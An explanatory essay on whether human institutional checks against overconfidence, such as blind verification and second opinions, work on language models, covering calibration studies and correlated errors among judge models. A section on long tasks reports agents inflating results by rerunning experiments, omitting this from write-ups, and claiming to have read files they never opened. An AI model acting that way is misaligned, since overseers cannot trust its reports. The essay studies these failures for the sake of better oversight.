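# Which institutional checks on human overconfidence also work on AI output

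## How do institutions catch people who are confident and wrong?

Institutions that rely on expert judgement use checks to catch experts who are confident and wrong. Hospitals ask a second doctor, courts let the other side's lawyer question the witness, laboratories repeat one another's measurements, and supervisors go through banks' books. The designers of these checks had in mind people who tire, defer to colleagues, worry about their jobs and like to be thought clever. Language models, AI systems trained to produce text, now make some of the judgements in hospitals, courts and banks, and they can be confidently wrong too. Whether an old check still catches these errors depends on why it worked on people.

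In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a bag of detonators and sent it abroad through Interpol. A computer search of the FBI's criminal file returned twenty candidates, and an examiner declared a match with the fourth-ranked one, an Oregon lawyer called Brandon Mayfield. The standard for declaring a match was 100 percent certainty. A second examiner and a unit chief checked the match and agreed, and agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. When his lawyers disputed the fingerprint, they chose an outside expert from names the FBI laboratory recommended. The judge appointed him, and he too concluded that the print was Mayfield's. All four were wrong. The print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody.

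*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, explains how the mistake happened. The two men's fingerprints were so alike that ten of the points examiners used to identify Mayfield were later used to identify Daoud. After finding that much agreement, the first examiner began to reason backwards. He saw small features in Mayfield's clean print and then "found" them in the murky one from Madrid, where they did not exist. The top left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield at all, and the examiners attributed this to a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person. Each of their explanations was plausible alone, but they relied on too many of them.

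Another laboratory caught the mistake. The Spanish police made their own comparison of Mayfield's prints with the disputed print and told the FBI on 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, that the result was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident", without first finding out why the Spaniards disagreed. The Spanish laboratory then put three teams on the print. They found seven features that seemed to fit Mayfield and several differences that they could not explain. Mayfield was still in custody on 19 May, when the Spaniards announced that a finger of another man, Daoud, fitted the whole print, including the top left. The next day the judge released Mayfield to home detention. One FBI supervisor recalled that his heart sank when he saw Daoud's print, but the examiner who had made the original match still thought the disputed print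 was Mayfield's.

The FBI's second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and some members of an international panel that the FBI convened said this knowledge had tainted the verification. The Inspector General's office found no compelling evidence that knowing about the match had caused the error, because the second examiner declined an interview and the court's expert, who was not a colleague, made the same mistake. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the judge had appointed the expert to review an FBI identification, so he presumably knew about the match too.

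The FBI changed its procedure anyway. In its riskiest cases, such as those that rest on a single print, it now uses blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes an FBI study of examiners' accuracy at the main decision points. Their identifications were right 99.8% of the time and their exclusions 85%. When other participants made the same comparisons independently, they caught every false match and most of the false exclusions.

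This strongly supports a second look, but if a second examiner caught every false match, the false matches in that study were individual slips that one competent person makes and another does not. Mayfield's print was different. A search through millions of prints brings up the closest look-alikes on file, even when the right finger is not there, and a close enough look-alike can fool several competent people in the same way. Independent checks are therefore much better at catching errors that people make separately than errors caused by evidence that misleads everybody.

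### Three forms of overconfidence

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things, which Moore and Healy (2008) set out to reconcile in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five answers right when you got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are true. In their example of overprecision, people who took a ten-question quiz are at least 90% sure that they scored below five, but 20% of them scored above five. If their confidence were justified, no more than 10% would have.

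People can show one form of overconfidence without showing another. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they are worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they are better than others. So correcting one form of overconfidence can leave another unchanged. For example, a radiologist who learns where she ranks among her colleagues doesn't learn how often she is wrong when she says she is certain.

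For anyone who has to act on somebody else's judgement, overprecision does the damage, and it supplies the working definition of overconfidence: stated or implied certainty that exceeds the actual rate of being right. The corresponding virtue is calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated person gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p*,

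P(right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

and overconfidence at that level is the amount by which *p* exceeds the share of right answers. At 100% there is no slack, so a single mistake breaks the match. The fingerprint examiners' 99.8% means about one wrong identification in 500, which is very good work and still awkward for a discipline whose practitioners, as the Inspector General's office notes, had historically claimed a zero error rate for their method and blamed mistakes on whoever applied it.

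Calibration describes a long run of judgements and cannot identify which ones are wrong. A doctor who is right about 80% of the diagnoses she is 80% sure of cannot tell from her confidence alone which fifth are wrong. If she is well calibrated, other people can use her confidence to judge how much checking her work needs, but somebody still has to check it.

Feeling certain doesn't protect people from error, because it removes their reasons to check again. *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which Albert Mannes and Don Moore asked people to estimate an uncertain quantity. More confident participants revised their estimates less, both when they learned how accurate they had been and when errors were penalized. Feedback on past mistakes and larger penalties for new ones are two of the main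 ways an institution can correct people, and the most confident participants responded least to both.

Jerome Groopman's *How Doctors Think* (2007) shows how long a diagnostic error can last. Anne Dodge had seen close to thirty doctors in fifteen years, with a diagnosis of anorexia and bulimia. Her internist told her to eat 3,000 calories a day, mostly easily digested carbohydrates such as cereal and pasta. She did, but her weight fell to 82 pounds, and the internist and a psychiatrist concluded that she was lying about eating. Then a gastroenterologist, Myron Falchuk, pushed her records aside and asked her to tell the story from the beginning. He ordered blood tests and an endoscopy. She had coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten, and the diet had been damaging her gut. She also had an eating disorder, which probably helped the old diagnosis survive because it was partly true. Seeing more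 doctors adds little checking when each one starts from the last doctor's conclusion.

### The usual safeguards

Institutions have invented many checks on people who are confident and wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists fifty, from the football referee to a Talmudic rule that frees the accused if the guilty verdict is unanimous, on the ground that a court where nobody spoke in his favour had stopped looking. Seven kinds of check recur across professions, and the list includes examples of most of them.

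A second opinion is a fresh judgement by someone who did not make the first one, and Swedish law gives patients a right to it for serious diagnoses. A checklist sets out steps that nobody may skip, however experienced, and pilots sign theirs before the flight. In adversarial review, somebody has the job of finding what is wrong. For four centuries the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Credential gating allows only people who have passed a test or hold a licence to do the task. Reputation is a less formal check, in which people remember who was wrong and stop asking them. Liability penalises whoever caused the harm. Under Hammurabi's code, around 1750 BC, a builder was put to death if a house he had built fell and killed its owner. Sign-off requires a named person to approve the work and answer for it, as an engineer does by stamping a drawing.

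### Detecting, deterring and selecting

A safeguard can detect errors people have already made, deter carelessness beforehand, or select who may act. Each kind depends on different conditions, and those conditions determine which safeguards can also work on AI.

Catching a confident mistake requires either an independent view or a definite standard to check the judgement against. The Spanish laboratory had an independent view. Dodge's endoscopy came close to providing a definite standard, since the state of her bowel did not depend on what any doctor expected to find. Double-entry bookkeeping is a purer example of such a standard. The clerk writes every sum in two places, and if the totals disagree there is a mistake, however confident the clerk is. Motive affects detection only indirectly, because a human checker has to be willing to look carefully and report what they find.

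Deterrence is meant to make people more careful before anything goes wrong. It requires a lasting identity, so that past mistakes can be held against a person, and it requires that person to have something to lose. Reputation and liability both depend on this, and so does accountability in general, which means having to explain a judgement to others who can impose consequences. Deterrence should do more against sloppiness than against sincere conviction, because someone who is quite certain sees no risk to be careful about, as Mannes and Moore's result would lead one to expect. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that under too much personal exposure people choose whatever is easiest to defend, and they mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The FBI laboratory had a great reputation to lose in 2004, but according to the Inspector General's office,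 overconfidence in the superiority of its examiners kept it from taking the Spanish objection seriously enough. It is therefore far from clear that its reputation made anyone more careful.

Selection is the earliest check, and it needs a test that predicts performance on the job. A person's record in different work can be a poor test, as the fingerprint case shows. Reporters discovered that the FBI's second examiner had made three false identifications between 1969 and 1974, and Mayfield's lawyers emphasized them. But he had made them as a clerk, comparing clean inked prints at about sixty decisions an hour. The investigators concluded that errors in such different work, thirty years earlier, did not show that he was unqualified to judge a smudged print from a crime scene. By 2004 he had a reputation as a skilled examiner, and the court's expert had a professional certification and several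 honours. Selection had done about all it could, but it could not identify the one case in which well-chosen people would fail.

Many safeguards combine detection and deterrence. A person who signs off on a report may find a mistake when she reads it (detection), and may read it more carefully because her name is on it (deterrence). If she signs without reading, the only part of the safeguard left is her name on the report.

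### Two explanations of why the checks work

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that institutions have always caught confident errors by putting "a person with something to lose" at a fixed point in the process. A scientific claim has to get past a reviewer with a reputation to protect before a journal prints it, a supervisor goes over a bank's balance sheet, and a pharmacist sees the doctor's prescription before the patient gets the drug. They therefore define control as having someone who can notice that something is seriously wrong, object, and halt and undo what the system is doing, and who stands to lose by failing to act. Most of their paper concerns the people who run AI laboratories, but they extend the argument to any hospital, bank or court that acts on a model's output. They think a machine cannot have the final say because it bears no loss. Three of the four authors disclose that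 they work on tools for this kind of decision review, which is a reason for some caution about their argument.

The paper uses its fifty mechanisms to illustrate principles, not as evidence that arrangements from other fields will transfer to AI. Some even count against its thesis, because they work without relying on anyone's stake. The two columns of a ledger can disagree regardless of what anyone has to lose. A stock exchange's circuit breaker stops trading at a level the exchange set beforehand, when everyone was calm. In Song China, officials sealed and copied out examination papers so that the examiner could not tell whose work he was marking, which removed bias whether or not he had anything to fear. It seems right that somebody with a job to lose must still act when the ledger fails to balance, but that makes the stake one ingredient among several. A stake can also encourage the wrong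 behaviour. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had its whole existence to lose and did lose it, but Enron was also paying it millions.

The rival view is that structure makes institutions reliable. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) observes that human organisations get dependable results without assuming reliable members. They expect people to have limited attention and interests of their own, so they divide duties, set some members to check others, and control who sees what. If that explains their reliability, nobody needs to be afraid for the checks to work. Waites adds that software can do part of this better than people can. A reviewer who is asked not to look up a manuscript's author may do it anyway, but a program cannot read a file it has no access to. Waites tried the idea on a document-writing system he built from language models of a single family,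 but the trial was not a controlled experiment.

Research on human organisations gives the structural view some support. Thomas Dietterich's *Robust human organizations* (2019) summarises work on "high reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems with very few errors. Their members hold frequent adversarial reviews, let anyone halt operations, and treat a lack of near misses as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. The US Navy adopted many such practices after the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. However, researchers inferred these habits from organisations that were already succeeding, and whose members had careers, and sometimes lives, at risk. The studies cannot show how the same structure would perform with members who had neither at risk.

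Both sides can cite Mayfield's case, so it does not settle the matter. All four people who got the print wrong had reputations to lose, which is evidence that stakes are not a sufficient safeguard. But the structure was also in place, with an examiner, a verifier and a unit chief, and the error still got through because the three shared a method, a laboratory and an answer. The Spanish laboratory had detected the problem by 13 April, but it had no power to stop anything in Oregon, and the people who did were not listening, which is close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues complain of.

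Human cases can't show whether a check works because of how the roles are divided or because the checkers have something to lose, since human checkers always have a stake. Language models make it possible to test the two explanations separately. If a model with nothing to lose catches errors as well as a careful person with the same information, then fear and pride only served to make people pay attention, and something else might do that instead. If models approve one another's mistakes however the roles are divided, that would count against the structural explanation, but it wouldn't show that checkers need a stake. The models might just as easily be failing because they are too much alike, as the FBI's three examiners were on one fingerprint in 2004.

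## Are language models overconfident in the way people are?

Language models are, on average, more confident than they are accurate, and the gap is widest on hard questions. People show the same pattern. Don Moore, the psychologist who helped distinguish the three forms of overconfidence in people, was among the researchers who measured this pattern in models.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put six sets of questions to eleven models. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis before they had results. The sets included true-or-false trivia, science questions, logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and reading comprehension. In another set, the models only judged whether a supplied answer was correct, and about half of those answers were. For every question, the models also gave the probability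 that they were right. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

That nine-point gap is an average of very different results. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got only 58.6% right. They did well on the science questions and the reading passages, and all but the smallest were underconfident there. Psychologists had documented this pattern in people by 1977 and call it the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence grows as a task gets harder and turns into underconfidence when the task is easy.

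### Guessing when somebody will die

Logic puzzles differ from science questions in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a task, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the age at which the person will die, then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess for a man who has turned 80 is almost certain to be within 20 years, while a guess based only on a person's sex is unlikely to be within one year.

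The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess *k* with a leeway of *r* years, it is

P(death between ages *k* − *r* and *k* + *r*) = Σ *S*(*i*) × *q*(*i*)

where the sum runs over every age *i* in that range, *S*(*i*) is the chance that this person lives to age *i*, and *q*(*i*) is the chance of dying at that age. The researchers could therefore compare a stated confidence of 30% with the actual odds of that guess, without waiting to see whether the guess came true.

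With one year's leeway, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With twenty years' leeway, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest because their confidence rose by only 46 points between the two, while the true probability rose by 82.

Michael and colleagues think overconfidence on hard tasks, in people and in models, arises mostly because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Making a task harder lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as the person or model detects the difficulty.

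Some models adjusted to difficulty much better than others. Five of the eleven were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On LifeEval, their confidence averaged 53.5% and their true probability of being right averaged 54.2%, so they had almost no overall bias. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% probability of being right. Each ten-point rise in difficulty added about seven points of overconfidence in the chat models and fewer than two in the reasoning models. People also become less overconfident when asked what information they lack, and Michael and colleagues see a parallel, but it is a loose one because the reasoning models differed from the chat models in more than their reasoning. The life tables may also have been in some models' training data.

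### Newer models

All eleven models in Michael and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have released several generations since. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the research group Epoch AI was testing Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index. The study's averages may not apply to those models. Later measurements cover some of the models released in between and show large differences between them.

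ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they kept private, so that no model could have trained on them. Some questions required spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The measure was the Brier score, the average of

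(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who picks one of four options at random and honestly reports 25% confidence can expect 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, slightly better than the human tester's 0.105. The tester was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so this comparison is weak evidence about people in general. The Brier score also combines two abilities, being right and knowing when you are right. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right. Giving every answer 70.5% confidence would have produced a score of 0.208, and the volunteer halved that by being surer of the right answers than of the wrong ones.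 Gemini got 82.7% right, for which the same calculation gives 0.143, and it improved on that by less than a third. The volunteer was therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the difference comes from harmless caution, because the better models gave 25% confidence on the unknowable questions and guessed right much more often than that.

The same study shows the effect of reasoning more clearly because it tested one model, GPT-5, at three levels of reasoning effort. The score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then stayed about the same (0.121) at high effort.

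The work that banks and law firms give models is very different from quiz questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six laboratories a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions that required them to combine facts from several files. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100 for all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence in those answers was 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5 also became slightly overconfident, with an average confidence of 93.5 and an accuracy of 88.9%.

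These gaps may be somewhat overstated. Sánchez found that his grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". The six models had stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of the answers originally graded wrong. In a provisional regrading, that share fell to about half, which still leaves many errors that a reader would have no reason to doubt.

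A model's overconfidence also depends on how it is asked to express doubt. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares three ways of doing so. It reports that in cases where the model should have been uncertain, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% of the time when it could abstain, and 80% of the time when it had to choose a number. A hospital that asks its software for a confidence score may therefore be using the worst of these three methods.

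### Knowing when not to answer

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can still make avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. A doctor who is 40% sure should usually order a test or ask someone. The equivalent for a model is to abstain, by declining to answer or saying it does not know.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that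 it answers wrongly, rather than declining or giving a partial answer. The net score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Suppose two models face 100 questions and give no partial answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 36 of 40 = 90% | 24 |
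| Model B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 5 of 50 = 10% | 45 |

Model A is more accurate because it has more factual knowledge. But when it lacks the answer, it nearly always fabricates one, so a user who relied on it would act on 36 false answers, compared with five for Model B. Most benchmarks report only accuracy and would rank Model A first, which gives developers a reason to train models to guess.

Real models have looked much like Model A. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort shared the top accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. That works out to about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions and a net score of about −10. The best net score at the time was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the version launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, yet the best net score on it is 67. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum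 setting has that score and the highest accuracy, 79%. From these rounded figures, it answered about 12 of every 100 questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it failed to get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, and it is a tiny model by current standards, so a low rate does not indicate wide knowledge.

A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is overconfident, either. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *k* points, answering with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, and this is positive only when

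*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

The net score sets *k* at 1, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. A perfectly calibrated model that was 60% sure of every answer would therefore score best by attempting every question. It would be wrong on 40% of them, and its hallucination rate would be 100%. Where the harm from a wrong answer is nine times the benefit of a right one, the model should not answer when it is less than 90% sure. Whoever deploys the model has to decide which of these settings applies, because a benchmark can't determine that.

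### Overconfidence in long tasks

Models increasingly work as agents, using tools and taking many steps before they report back. Users rarely ask these agents to state their confidence as a percentage, so the agents express it through what they claim to have done and found.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch allowed for its slowness and removed improvements due to luck.

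The write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol both implied success. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs. Results vary at random between such runs, so picking the best one would make even a useless method look better. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both write-ups explained at length mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those mechanisms were based on.

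This may be worse than overconfidence. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or just incoherent. The write-up misleads the reader in any case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better calibration could correct an honest misjudgement, but it would not fix a report that omits what is in the agent's own log, so somebody would have to read the log.

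In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026), NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked twelve agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the log of files the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs the agent skipped some files, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with misleading reports as in runs that covered every file. In one security audit, described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files and then reported that it had read the full source. It missed all four planted defects, including one in a file it had opened.

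Agents can also misjudge the quality of work they actually did. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a trial in which agents had six days to investigate the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. Poor judgement of what is good enough to publish was one of five recurring faults. According to the trade publication R&D World, one agent declared its project finished with seven hours left, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. This resembles the FBI laboratory's conduct in April 2004, when it restated its conclusion despite having received an objection.

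### Similar errors, different causes

An agent that reads 42% of the lines and signs off on all of them behaves like a tired auditor, though not because of fatigue. Some psychologists explain human overconfidence by motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself. Models show the hard-easy effect too, though they need not have any such wish. This is some evidence that people don't need that motive to show the effect either.

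The evidence is weaker because models learned from human writing. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the chat models' confidence figures on LifeEval were multiples of five, which is also how people report confidence. If models learned that habit from people, they may have learned others. Noise is enough to explain the hard-easy effect, but the study cannot rule out imitation.

People and language models are much alike in how their stated confidence compares with their results. An institution can therefore treat a model much as it would a new colleague, by measuring how often it is right at each level of confidence and trusting it least on hard cases. But a fluent, detailed explanation is weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person. A person who can explain a complicated design this way has usually had to study it, while a model writes fluently both when it is right and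 when it has made something up.

Sánchez prepared his audit with Fable 5, one of the models he was auditing. It gave him accurate tables of his results and three unsupported claims about how the study worked, and he noticed no obvious difference in tone. He caught the problem because the claims were inconsistent with each other, and then went back to the source documents. This is a single incident, but it shows why a reader who has checked the numbers in a model's report still knows little about whether the explanation next to them is correct.

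Models also differ from people because one model does the work of thousands of colleagues, and a fault in it can appear in all of its copies. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models typed copies of three short handwritten answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The boy's answer was the most formal, and DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults in 38 of 42 separate sessions. Across the whole task, its confidence averaged 88%, but it matched 23% of the answers correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Five of the six models were no more likely to be right when they were more confident.

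Three texts are too few to show how common such faults are, and the faults do not always recur so consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the boy's answer correctly in 20 of 40 sessions, so asking it again would often have produced a different answer. Fable 5 was right in 33 of 36 sessions and was underconfident, averaging 67% confidence on a task where it was 94% accurate.

After each session, Lee told the models the true ages and asked what had led them to their choices. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. A person who realized this might read the next teenager who writes formally differently, but the model did not carry the insight into its next session. Feedback reaches every copy of a model only if somebody changes the model or its instructions. When Lee added one sentence reminding the models that writers adapt their style to their readers, one model's accuracy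 rose by 21 points and another's reached the maximum. The three weakest models, including DeepSeek V4, showed no detectable improvement.

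## Does a second opinion help when both opinions come from models?

Second opinions work well when people give them. Some of the clearest numbers come from breast screening, where doctors read thousands of scans and later learn which women had cancer. In the southern Netherlands, two radiologists read every scan, each without knowing the other's decision. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 of these examinations for about two years. The first reader called back 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second reader called back another 612 and found 82 more cancers, which raised the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per thousand scans.

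Most of the extra recalls were false alarms, since 530 of those 612 women did not have cancer. The programme recalls a woman if either radiologist wants to, so a second reader can only add recalls. Neither reader caught another 168 cancers. Six of these were found only because the technician who took the scan had flagged it, and 162 appeared before the next screening round. By this count the first reader missed 250 cancers and the second caught 82 of them, about a third. The true share may be higher, because some of the 162 were probably not visible yet.

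A smaller comparison, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, found less benefit. Among 28,636 women, two readers found 148 cancers and one reader found 137, a difference in detection rate that could be due to chance. The programme resolved disagreements by consensus or arbitration, and recalls rose only from 4.6% to 4.8% with a second reader.

Larger groups can catch more cases and raise fewer false alarms by voting. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined several radiologists' independent readings by majority and by two kinds of quorum. Every rule found more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, took written cases from an online platform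 and merged doctors' separate lists of possible diagnoses into one ranked list. Individual doctors were 62.5% accurate, pairs 75.1% and groups of nine 85.6%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Pooling doctors' diagnoses could improve accuracy*. Going from one doctor to two therefore raised accuracy more than going from two to nine.

In 2016 Ralf Kurvers and colleagues studied when a group of doctors outperforms its best member, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Pooling diagnoses beat the best doctor in the group only when the members were about equally accurate, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. When their accuracy differed too much, it was better to rely on the best doctor, presumably because several weaker doctors can outvote the best one in a majority vote.

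### Separate authors, the same mistakes

A second opinion of similar accuracy does not help if it is wrong about the same cases as the first. Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, which researchers proposed in 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority of their outputs. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs and their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million runs.

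Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threat worth intercepting. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed together.

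The joint failures happened because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because anyone had copied. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce the faults behind these failures.

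To avoid checking outputs by hand, some engineers at the time wanted to run two versions of a program on many inputs and treat the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Companies now rely on agreement in the same way when they use a judge model, a language model that grades or checks another model's output, and pass whatever it accepts. The Swedish railways used their two programs more cautiously, switching the signals to red whenever the programs disagreed. Agreement alone doesn't prove that an output is correct, since both programs may have the same fault, but at least one must be wrong when they disagree, so the railways' approach is sound even if the programs share many faults.

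The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing a program several times was always expensive, and that language models have made it cheap enough for people to experiment with again. The benefit still depends on whether the versions fail independently.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

How much a second checker helps depends on how often each checker is wrong and how much their errors overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes this relationship for two checkers who judge the same claims. The paper uses the term "false agreement" for cases where both accept the same false claim, which leaves no disagreement to alert anyone to the error.

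Take only the false claims. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first checker accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both checkers are wrong, so its average is the rate of false agreement. By definition, the covariance of the two errors is

average of *E*₁*E*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂

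and the error correlation, *r*, is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance if the errors were unrelated. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the errors tend to occur together.

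Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and a better one accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the better checker accepts 50, and the weaker one can still catch some of those.

| Error correlation | False claims both accept, out of 1,000 | Share of the better checker's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 21 | 57% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 quadruples the number of errors that nobody notices. The last row shows the worst case, in which the weaker checker repeats every mistake the better one makes. The correlation there is 0.69 rather than 1 because the weaker checker also makes 50 mistakes that the better one doesn't.

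The two error rates are not enough to determine which row applies. An organisation could measure each checker's accuracy carefully, find 90% and 95%, and still not know whether the pair misses one false claim in 200 or one in 20.

### Nine judges and about two votes

For more than two judges, a formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry as much information as the actual panel:

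effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation over all pairs of them. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine. If φ is 1, they count as one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli took the most common human label as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

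9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

Adding judges would hardly help. As the number of judges *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6 independent judges here, and any five of the nine were already equivalent to 1.96 on average.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation that kept the judges' error patterns but made their errors independent, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Someone who took a unanimous panel as near-certain proof would be badly overconfident, even if each model was honest about its own uncertainty.

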